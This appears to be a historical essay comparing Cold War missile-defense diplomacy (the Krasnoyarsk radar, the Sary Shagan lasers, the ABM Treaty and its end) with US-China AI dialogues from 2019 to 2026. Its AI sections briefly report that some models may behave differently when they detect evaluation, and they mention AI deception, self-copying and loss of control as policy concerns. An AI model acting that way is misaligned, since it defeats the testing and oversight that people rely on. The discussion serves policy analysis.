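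The Soviets chose Krasnoyarsk for practical reasons. They needed to watch for missiles coming from the northeast, and a site the treaty allowed, such as Norilsk in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes Savel'yev and Detinov, the former Soviet insiders, as writing that the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff swayed the decision toward Krasnoyarsk and that cost was the deciding factor.

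According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman 2010), a secret CIA report of June 1986 had already reached much the same conclusion. That December Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee official whose papers Podvig used, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward (Kataev 1986). The two documents were closer to each other than to their own governments' public statements. The Pentagon was still warning of a nationwide defense, while Moscow maintained that the radar was for tracking satellites.

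### A proposal to show the lasers

Velikhov first wanted to take Americans to a different site, the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan. The Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* claimed that two lasers there could attack satellites, and illustrated the claim with a drawing of a white beam rising from a domed building. Velikhov, the scientific director of the laser work, knew that the equipment was far too weak. His *Reference note* of February 7, 1987, proposed that Gorbachev use his speech at the coming Moscow forum to invite five to eight American scientists and journalists to visit the range on a four-hour trip.

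He argued that the claim was doing harm. American officials were using it to justify leaving the ABM Treaty, and the British foreign secretary had said it finally persuaded him to support British participation in SDI. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was partly in favor of a visit, but the commander of air defense thought visitors might guess future Soviet plans.

In the National Security Archive's *Reference Note On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, the Central Committee's defense staff advised against the visit. One of the lasers was so old that it looked "like a museum item." Another had a power of about five kilowatts, a thousandth of the five megawatts that Sagdeev's group had assumed for a prototype space weapon. The staff thought the Americans would conclude either that Soviet technology was extremely backward or that the Soviets were hiding something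 better. They also asked why the country should prove that it lacked a means of countering SDI.

Soviet participants at the 1967 Moscow meeting had probably kept quiet about their defenses for much the same reason. On February 12 the Central Committee turned Velikhov down.

### Four hours at Krasnoyarsk

Seven months later Velikhov got permission to show Americans the radar. The visit grew out of his work with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group whose scientists had been monitoring the Soviet nuclear test site with seismometers since 1986. In early September 1987 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the council, brought a delegation to see the monitoring stations. Cochran told Peace Magazine that they had just returned to Moscow, at about six in the evening, when Velikhov telephoned to say they were leaving for Siberia at midnight.

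The party included three Democratic congressmen (Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody), four congressional staff members, some journalists, Cochran and the seismologist Charles Archambeau. Cochran remembered that their hosts reluctantly let them inside for a few minutes. But the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), published days after the trip, describes a four-hour visit that included several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building. The visitors took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete.

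The visitors thought the radar station was shoddy and at least two years from completion. Downey said that an American inspector would have condemned it. They found no reinforced walls to protect it from a nuclear explosion, an odd omission if Soviet officers meant to direct a nuclear battle from there.

The spacing of the receivers was better evidence, because a builder cannot easily change it later. In a radar of this kind, the receiving elements usually sit about half a wavelength apart, so a visitor who can see the spacing can estimate the frequency. Radars of the Krasnoyarsk type reportedly worked at about 150 megahertz, which corresponds to a wavelength of two meters:

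300,000,000 meters per second ÷ 2 meters = 150,000,000 cycles per second

Modern battle-management radars used frequencies more than ten times as high as the Krasnoyarsk radar's. At a tenth of the frequency, an antenna of the same size produces a beam about ten times as wide, so it locates a warhead less precisely. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere also blind low-frequency radars more easily. Cochran and his companions concluded that the radar was for early warning, not battle management.

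The congressmen also declared that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time," presumably because it was unfinished. This was much less convincing, because the treaty prohibited an early-warning radar in that place facing that way. The evidence that the Soviets were not building a battle-management radar therefore helped to show that they were violating the treaty.

State Department spokesman Charles Redman said that the findings did not change the American position and that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter. He suspected that the radar visit was a publicity effort before the Soviet foreign minister's trip to Washington the following week, though he called it a small but welcome step toward openness.

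*Radar enigma*, a commentary published in The Christian Science Monitor that month, disputed the technical conclusion. It pointed out that any radar has to be above ground and that Soviet equipment was usually crude. More seriously, it argued that a mediocre radar might be good enough after a Soviet first strike, when it would face only a few disorganized American missiles. Gell-Mann had used the same reasoning against defending cities.

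A radar does not have to be good to be of some use, and Gershwin had explained how the Krasnoyarsk radar could help better radars. But the legal radars on the Soviet border could pass on data too. In a memorandum attached to Powell's, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, Reagan's science adviser, William Graham, argued more broadly that all these radars, legal and illegal, formed part of the base for a territorial defense. If he was right, moving the Krasnoyarsk radar to the coast would have ended the violation without removing the danger.

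There were also some grounds for suspecting Soviet intentions. In 1985 the leadership had approved D-20, a large research program on ground-based missile defenses, which the visitors could not have learned about by looking at a radar. They could show that this particular building was poorly suited to battle management, and they were probably right about that.

### The admission

On October 23, 1987, Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only its dismantlement.

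The Soviet leadership still hoped to get something in return. In *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a document from the National Security Archive dated that November, senior officials suggested mothballing Krasnoyarsk if the United States did the same with its new radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow considered violations. As a last resort, they would dismantle the Soviet equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. Sagdeev told Peace Magazine that people in the arms industry later proposed turning the radar into an instrument for international science, with Velikhov promoting the idea. Sagdeev thought everyone would see this as nonsense.

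Meanwhile, the radar was putting the treaty at risk. By July 1988, Reagan's advisers were divided over whether to call it a material breach, according to Powell's memorandum to Reagan. A material breach is a violation serious enough to give the other party grounds for suspending or ending a treaty. Graham wanted the declaration, but *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci* acknowledged that the radar alone was a less severe threat than a territorial defense would be.

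In September 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. The next month Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this explanation because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memorandum about trading the radar away.

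The visit probably deserves little credit for this outcome. The Senate had voted 93 to 2 to demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar, well-known American supporters of arms control had also called it a violation, and Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons that he was unlikely to get while the radar stood. The visit probably mattered more in Washington, where members of Congress could now say from their own observation that the radar was a poor reason to abandon the ABM Treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Shevardnadze later cited the visit as a precedent when he asked Shultz to let Soviet experts see American sites in Greenland and Alaska.

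### The laser at Sary Shagan

Velikhov took Americans to the laser site on July 8, 1989, more than two years after the Central Committee refused. Von Hippel told Hoffman that what he saw was "sort of a relic." The lasers resembled industrial ones that anyone could buy in the West, and the computer consisted of transistor boards wired together. The operators had been trying to bounce a beam off a satellite and detect the reflection. According to von Hippel and colleagues, they had never succeeded, even with a satellite that carried a special reflector.

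American estimates had been very different. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* printed a claim that the twin lasers at Sary Shagan could destroy satellites in low orbit and damage sensors on much higher satellites. A laser that cannot produce a detectable reflection from a mirror in orbit cannot do either.

The visitors were right about the hardware, but the Soviet account was incomplete. Velikhov had written in 1987 that the complex was only for tracking satellites. In its note, the defense staff described the five-kilowatt laser as part of a mock-up for guiding space-defense weapons and said that a specialist would recognize it as such. The staff also mentioned a newer antisatellite project, Gamma, which was due to have an experimental module at the range by 1991. The Pentagon had mistaken a failed weapons program for a successful one. A short visit could correct that mistake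 without revealing what Soviet designers were planning elsewhere on the range.

### What the treaty meant by a missile defense

In October 1985, while it was accusing the Soviets of breaking the treaty, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of it that became known as the broad interpretation. Article V had traditionally been understood to prohibit developing or testing any missile defense in space. The administration now held that it covered only the technology of 1972, so the United States could develop and test lasers and other new devices in orbit and would need Soviet agreement only to deploy them.

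The argument depended on the word "currently" in Article II, which defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read Article V as covering only the items on that list. He could point out that the Soviets had long resisted a ban on future systems, and that a separate statement attached to the treaty dealt with defenses based on "other physical principles," which seems unnecessary if the articles already covered such defenses.

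The negotiating record favored his opponents. In December 1971 Raymond Garthoff, an American negotiator, had proposed the word "currently" because both sides recognized that future systems were possible. The Soviet negotiators accepted it but told him that some of their own delegation had strongly objected, which would make little sense if the word changed nothing. The separate statement also had a purpose on the traditional reading. Article V permitted research on new defenses at fixed land sites, so the negotiators still had to settle whether either side could deploy them.

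Reagan explained the change at a press conference, quoted by Burr, saying that the narrow interpretation could "interfere with and set us back" as SDI progressed. The dispute over how to interpret the treaty was behind Gorbachev's demand at Reykjavik that space weapons be confined to the laboratory. Congress resisted the broad interpretation, and American tests continued to follow the narrow one, which the Clinton administration officially restored in the 1990s.

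### The American withdrawal

George W. Bush's administration did not try to fit its plans within the treaty. Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, said openly that the treaty was so restrictive that almost any use of equipment that was not ground-based would violate it. According to Burr, writing in November 2001, the Pentagon wanted to test missile defenses with radars designed for other purposes, put ten interceptor silos in Alaska and develop a space-based laser. Bush and his advisers regarded the treaty as a relic of the Cold War and cited Iraq and North Korea as possible sources of missile attack.

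Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on December 13, 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. He said the treaty hindered his government's ability to protect Americans from future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. To sum up Bush's attitude, Sagdeev quoted him as saying that friends do not need treaties.

Bush's argument for a thin missile defense was stronger than the case for one had been in 1967. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and a government such as North Korea's might have only a few missiles, so a small system could conceivably stop them all. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to reduce their deployed strategic warheads. The end of the ABM Treaty did not set off an immediate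 arms race.

The slower effects are harder to judge. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a maneuvering warhead, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. Russian designers may have wanted to build them anyway, as Soviet designers had wanted many of the projects they justified by SDI.

China had more immediate reason to worry than Russia. The United States eventually deployed 44 long-range interceptors, enough to engage 11 warheads if it fired four at each. That would make almost no difference to Russia, which had well over 1,000 warheads that could reach the United States. But China had only about 20 missiles with that range in 2002. If an American first strike destroyed three-quarters of them, five single-warhead missiles would be left, and the interceptors could engage all five. Shchukin had complained in 1967 that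 a defense against third parties, which then meant China, was bound to be ambiguous, but for China the threat was clear.

### Golden Dome

American officials had said since 2002 that their defenses were not meant for Russian or Chinese missiles. President Trump dropped this restriction on January 27, 2025, when he ordered plans for a shield against attack by any enemy, including "peer" powers. His order called for interceptors in orbit that would destroy missiles soon after launch. In May he estimated the cost of the program, by then called Golden Dome, at $175 billion and said it would be ready in about three years.

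Its supporters argue that American policy had fallen behind the threat, since Russia and China had built new kinds of missiles while the United States prepared only for small attacks. They also think a partial shield could discourage a limited strike, because an attacker firing only a few missiles could not be sure that any would get through. In 1987, *Radar enigma* recommended a modest version of SDI for a similar reason.

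Critics point to the number of interceptors. One in low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes, so at any moment nearly all of them are in the wrong place. Suppose one in 500 is close enough to a given missile base to hit a missile while its engine burns. If the enemy adds ten missiles there and can launch them together, the United States needs 5,000 more interceptors:

10 × 500 = 5,000

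The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. The idea was familiar to older Soviet physicists. Von Hippel and colleagues noted in July 2026 that a leading figure in the Soviet missile industry had proposed orbiting interceptors in the early 1980s, shortly before the Reagan administration did, and that Soviet reviewers of such proposals had emphasized the interceptors' vulnerability.

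Russia and China condemned Golden Dome in a joint statement on May 8, 2025. They called it deeply destabilizing and said Washington was denying the connection between offensive and defensive weapons. In September Putin offered to observe the limits in New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He warned that American preparations to put interceptors in space could undo this.

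Trump's order also committed the United States to guaranteeing its own second-strike capability, which Russia and China say they want for themselves. But both are asking for more restraint than they practice, since Russia still maintains the missile defense around Moscow and China has tested its own interceptors.

### Whether the treaty rested on a common doctrine

Russia and China now make the argument that Americans brought to Udaipur in 1964, and the American government rejects it. This is a complete reversal only if the Soviet and American governments held the same view in the 1970s. Podvig (2013) found that neither country ever had a uniform and consistent view of SDI, and the same seems largely true of the earlier ABM Treaty.

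In his Arms Control Wonk article on Krasnoyarsk, Michael Krepon argues that by accepting the treaty's rules on radars, each country showed the other that it accepted its own vulnerability. But Ustinov and the General Staff broke those rules to save money. They were apparently not planning a nationwide defense, and they do not seem to have considered the rules important enough to justify building the radar in the far north. American officials treated the ban on testing in space similarly when it interfered with SDI.

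Some of the men who wrote the treaty had doubts at the time. Shchukin, who had called thin defenses a "cobweb" in 1967, later joined the Soviet delegation to the arms talks. In December 1971, five months before the signing, the Americans were pressing for a ban on deploying future kinds of missile defense. Shchukin said that new technology might make the permitted sites more efficient, and asked why anyone should prohibit that. Paul Nitze replied that a limit of 100 interceptors would mean little if each could do the work of many. Shchukin then suggested that neither country deploy such systems until both had agreed on specific limits for them, a compromise the negotiators later adopted.

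## American and Chinese dialogues on AI, 2019 to 2026

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began holding private meetings about artificial intelligence and national security. Much like the scientists at Udaipur in 1964, the participants were discussing a technology with military uses that both countries were developing quickly, and their governments had not begun to negotiate about it. Official talks followed in 2024, lapsed after a single meeting, and resumed in 2026.

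R. David Edelman, an American participant, compared these talks with the Cold War ones in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said that Washington and Moscow had sometimes managed to discuss questions of national security, and that AI would have to be another such question. He also said that the American-Chinese dialogue depended on mutual interest, because the two governments did not trust each other.

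### The unofficial meetings

Like SADS, the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue is bilateral and mostly about security, and former American officials are prominent in it. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li counts twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings, much as the Ford Foundation paid for SADS. Li, a recent graduate who has worked at several Chinese research institutes, is enthusiastic about this kind of cooperation.

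The group's most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, which it published in August 2024 and last updated in January 2026. The glossary sets American and Chinese definitions side by side, so readers can see where they differ without either government having to adopt the other's.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more like Pugwash, because scientists dominate them and issue public statements. The Safe AI Forum, an American organization, has convened five since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing meeting, in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines". One concerned AI systems that copy themselves without human direction, and another the use of AI to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed systems that deceive people. The participants there included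 Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

Such meetings have become common. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, has counted twelve unofficial dialogues between China and Western countries, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. Ryan Hass, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic." He blamed poor diplomatic preparation,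 which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda.

The delegations in Moscow in 1967 had also arrived with different agendas, but there the Americans simply accepted the Soviet one.

Each delegation in Geneva had a sensible reason for the subject it chose. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to build the most capable AI models, and the United States restricts sales of those chips to China. A Chinese diplomat who heard Americans describe the dangers of powerful models could reasonably ask whether they mainly wanted to stop China from building any, and an American could reasonably suspect that China was interested in safety only as a way to get chips.

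Later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva dialogue with this agreement, so the meeting may have been more useful than it looked. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

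President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

On September 20, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

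Xi came to Washington a few days later. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), includes a China-U.S. AI Dialogue, with its next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

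In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was more reserved in September, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026), quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control and guard against its security risks, but did not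 mention an agreement about military decisions. Neither report describes a session of the AI Dialogue.

### What each side says it fears

The unofficial meetings are private, so outsiders know the participants' fears mainly from their public remarks. Edelman said both sides were anxious about "sleepwalking" into a conflict. His Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, has warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

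Suppose an American AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, is testing a company's network and breaks into a Chinese power utility by mistake. Chinese engineers can see that the intrusion came from American computers, but they may not be able to tell whether anyone ordered it. American officials could use the new channel to say it was an accident. But they would say the same if it were an attack, so China would have little reason to believe them unless it could check part of the story or the Americans had been honest about earlier incidents.

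China might also decline to answer. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the American defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline between the two countries. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Both sides also fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Chinese experts have been at least as willing as Americans to talk about loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot stop. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy institute, warned in May 2026 that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other trouble.

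Each country also fears the other. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on China's AI development. Kimmel cites an opinion article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Trump has said that slowing down would help China catch up, and Bessent has called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

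Participants can discuss accidents and terrorists fairly freely because doing so accuses neither government and reveals no weakness. But some Chinese distrust American talk of safety, much as some Soviets distrusted the assurance that the thin American missile defense was meant for China.

Edelman said he had heard a less comfortable admission from Beijing, that AI was moving faster than even the Chinese government could keep up with. This is a mild version of what Ruina asked the Soviets for in 1967.

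### Meetings seven months apart

The Brookings and Tsinghua group has been better than SADS at meeting when relations were bad. It met through a pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Official talks have been interrupted more easily. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change.

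Hass said that progress in the unofficial dialogue had been "very jagged." Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the discussions suddenly became more productive. This is a good reason to meet repeatedly. In Moscow, Ruina got only a few of the answers he wanted in three days, and the group's next listed session was almost two years later.

But the twelve rounds since October 2019 have been about seven months apart on average, which is a long time in AI. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on standard tests by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If the group had met in February and again in September, its members could have come to the second meeting with a badly outdated idea of which country was ahead and by how much.

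The Cold War scientists had much more time. In 1967 Wiesner could look five years ahead, and Gell-Mann's argument about cheap countermeasures was almost twenty years old when Soviet scientists used a version of it against SDI. A finding about what a particular AI model can do may be out of date before the next meeting.

Knowledge of how to test models should last longer, though testing methods also have to change. The participants' acquaintance with one another should also last longer, and would let them call or write between meetings. The size of the group may be a problem. Ruina thought seventeen participants might be too many for a frank discussion of weapons, and the Brookings and Tsinghua delegations have included more than twice as many experts.

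### Experts, officials and companies

Li describes a difference in access to leaders that resembles the one between Soviet and American scientists. Chinese institutions that study AI governance are closer to the state than American ones, which gives their researchers more influence over policy. This closeness also makes it harder for an American to know whether a Chinese colleague is expressing a personal view or delivering a message, the same difficulty Doty had with Millionshchikov.

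Li thinks that the American researchers who meet the Chinese and the experts who brief Congress on AI work in largely separate professional circles. If so, the American participants have less access than Wiesner and Ruina did. Li may exaggerate the separation, since Edelman and Hass have both worked in government. But people who have worked in government don't necessarily know how the latest models work, and Geneva showed that a country can send people who understand only one side of the subject.

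The larger change since the Cold War is that private companies now hold much of the technical knowledge. A Soviet official such as Shchukin could learn what his country's interceptors could do because the state was building them. Edelman pointed out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is essentially a private invention with a lot of academic help, so no government has a monopoly on it. He added that "intergovernmental" talks generally exclude companies, even though companies understand AI best.

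Singer wants the American government to work closely with the leading developers, both to keep the talks technically accurate and to avoid giving away secrets. He also warns officials that the companies have their own interests. A company might exaggerate a danger to get rules that its competitors would struggle to meet, or play it down to avoid rules altogether. The Soviet arms industry also had its own interests when it gave advice about SDI.

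Private ownership also makes it harder for a government to keep a promise. Once Brezhnev had agreed to limit interceptors, he could order Soviet factories to stop making them. An American president who agreed with Xi that every powerful model should pass certain tests would have to get several companies to comply, and might need Congress's help.

Experts can still check a result independently, which officials cannot easily do for them. Singer writes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. A Chinese official has more reason to take a danger seriously if a laboratory in Shanghai has measured it than if an American diplomat has described it.

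### Questions, definitions and tests

Written questions suited Millionshchikov in 1967 and could be just as useful now. Kimmel suggests that before official talks, the American government publicly invite companies, scientists and other experts to answer several questions. One is which safety efforts will be less successful if they leave out the other country's government. Another is what early warning signs of future risks can be seen in the latest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

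The glossary could help prevent disputes like the one in Moscow over the word "thin." Xi, for instance, has called for AI that is "secure and controllable." Kimmel warns that such words can mean protecting users or protecting a country's technology industry from foreign threats. If each government signs an agreement with its own meaning in mind, each may later accuse the other of breaking it.

The White House said in September that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." But China's official list of results still uses "AI," and so did Xi in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's English report. Both governments also say they want a relationship of "strategic stability." American and Soviet negotiators understood this phrase differently from each other in 1985, though both were talking about nuclear weapons. The new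 Chinese version concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

The understanding about human involvement needs a definition more urgently. Suppose an AI system proposes 500 targets and an officer has eight hours to approve them. The officer has slightly less than a minute for each one:

8 × 60 × 60 ÷ 500 = 57.6 seconds

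A human is involved in every decision, but may have little idea whether the system is right. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, has tried to be more precise about nuclear weapons. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines and detailed ways to assess the risks.

A glossary can show two people that they mean different things by the same word, but neither has to say what worries them. The eleven questions from the Moscow meeting had the same limitation.

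Some written answers could also be dangerous. Developers often use a "red team" to try to make a model misbehave, so that they can correct the problem before releasing it. Singer thinks the two countries should compare how they organize such teams, but he would not let them share the prompts they use to extract sensitive information or the specialized biological knowledge they have put into models. A Soviet officer in 1967 had to worry only about what the Americans would do with an answer, while an AI researcher also has to worry that a terrorist could use it, even if the other government is trustworthy.

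### Chips and safety

The talks on missile defense became easier after Wiesner agreed to discuss offense and defense together. The nearest equivalent now would be to discuss AI safety together with American controls on chips.

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to cap the computing power any company could use to train a model at the level American companies had reached, Chinese companies would be allowed to catch up, but export controls would make it hard for them to get the chips. A cap at the Chinese level would require the Americans to give up their lead. Kimmel compares China's behavior in AI to its behavior in nuclear weapons, where it appears to be racing for parity so that it does not have to negotiate from a weaker position. Soviet leaders also found it easier to limit missile defense once they had roughly caught up in land-based missiles.

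Singer nevertheless rejects any deal in which the United States relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Kimmel would keep export controls in the economic talks, where the governments already discuss them. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the governments kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI. The US Commerce Department then tightened the controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It also restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

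A Cold War example also supports keeping the subjects apart. Gorbachev got his treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after he separated that issue from SDI.

Whether to link two subjects therefore depends on whether an agreement on one would be worth having without the other. A test that shows whether a model can help a terrorist make a biological weapon is useful to China whatever happens to chip controls, so the two countries can discuss it separately. A limit on how powerful a model may be is much harder to separate from chip controls, because it would affect the country behind very differently from the country ahead.

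### Counting software

Many of the more ambitious proposals would require each country to know what the other was doing. Satellites were largely enough to verify compliance with the ABM Treaty, because they could find large radars well before construction was finished.

Like those radars, the largest data centers are conspicuous, and they need a lot of chips and electricity. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions for a bank. The chips may not even be in the country that is using them. Anyone with a finished model can copy it in a few hours, so limiting the number of copies would be almost meaningless.

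A visit would help less than it did at Krasnoyarsk, where Americans could learn a good deal by looking at the radar, which its builders could not turn another way for an inspection. To learn what an AI model can do, visitors would have to test it, and its developers might not want to let them. The tests can also mislead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told a Brookings audience in October 2026 that some systems may behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated.

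Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would declare their computing power and pause the training of new models by 2029. He doubts that China would be transparent enough, and thinks it might see the deal as a covert attempt to contain it. He also recalls a 2015 agreement in which the two governments promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

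Sheehan proposes a more modest alternative, in which the two countries exchange safety techniques without binding promises. For instance, they could compare ways to test for loss of control or to build a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that a model cannot escape. Neither country would have to verify what the other did with the advice, because each would have its own reasons to use it.

### Ready for an opening

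When the SALT negotiations opened in 1969, Soviet and American scientists had been discussing missile defense for more than five years. By the 2024 Geneva meeting, the Brookings and Tsinghua group had been discussing AI for four and a half years. The official delegations still came with incompatible agendas, so unofficial preparation is not enough unless officials prepare too.

The unofficial experts seem to have been better placed in 2026. On May 12, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao called for cooperation on narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlapped. She suggested technical exchanges on testing models, joint or parallel exercises about AI risks, discussions of terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. By November the governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, and Bessent expected an exchange on testing.

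Officials may have arrived at these ideas without the unofficial talks. The United States proposed the incident channel, and governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, so Bessent's advisers hardly needed Xiao to suggest one. Evidence that an idea came first also failed to settle whether Pugwash had produced the ABM Treaty. But Xiao, a Chinese expert, had publicly supported such a channel four months before the Americans announced their proposal, and this support may have made it easier for Beijing to accept.

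Preparation for AI talks also goes out of date faster. An explanation of why missile defense might encourage a first strike could still be used years later, when a leader wanted it. Methods for testing AI models have to be ready when the political opportunity comes and suit that year's models. The official dialogue could help if it becomes regular. Sheehan and Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that this was one of their main hopes for it. Chan also stressed that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can engage seriously, which limits what experts can do on their own.

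### Whether the comparison misleads

James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, said in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI. He said the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data negotiators would need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

Lewis's objection applies more strongly to the ABM Treaty than to Pugwash. The scientists at Udaipur were not negotiating, and they had good reason to talk because they saw the risks so differently. Singer thinks American and Chinese views of AI risk have moved closer since 2024, because China has begun to invest more in safety and Americans are no longer alone in taking extreme risks seriously.

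The shortage of data is a more serious problem for the comparison. A Soviet physicist who doubted an American exchange ratio could recalculate it, but no comparable calculation exists for the chance that people will lose control of an AI system. Experts within each country disagree about that danger, so an American who persuades a Chinese colleague may only have passed on one side of an American argument.

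A small survey by Kimmel suggests that people who attend unofficial AI talks are also more hopeful than those who have negotiated with China. He asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would generally be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of AI to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every subject. Kimmel found most of the respondents through his own professional contacts, so the results are weak evidence, but Edelman's colleagues should probably take the former officials' experience seriously.

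Hass asked Edelman what he would say to people who doubt that outsiders can contribute. Edelman answered that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of every issue. An unofficial group can explore ideas, and both governments can use or ignore the results and deny any connection with them. He hoped such a group had better ideas than diplomats, but he did not claim it had better access. This claim is more modest than the one Millionshchikov made for Pugwash in 1972, and much easier to defend.

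### Whom the talks serve

Other critics think the talks help China. As Kimmel, who disagrees with them, summarizes their case, they argue that long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which suits Beijing in some areas, and let China look like a responsible power while giving up very little. They add that China was slow to carry out earlier promises on trade and hacking, and that its companies have trained their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. They see no reason to expect China to behave better on safety.

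Kimmel concedes that some of these points are fair. He answers that the United States should keep disputes such as export controls in other talks, accept that it will never agree with China about censorship, and still cooperate against dangers that threaten both countries. He adds that American officials may have their own reasons to talk and do nothing, such as wanting something respectable to announce after a difficult summit.

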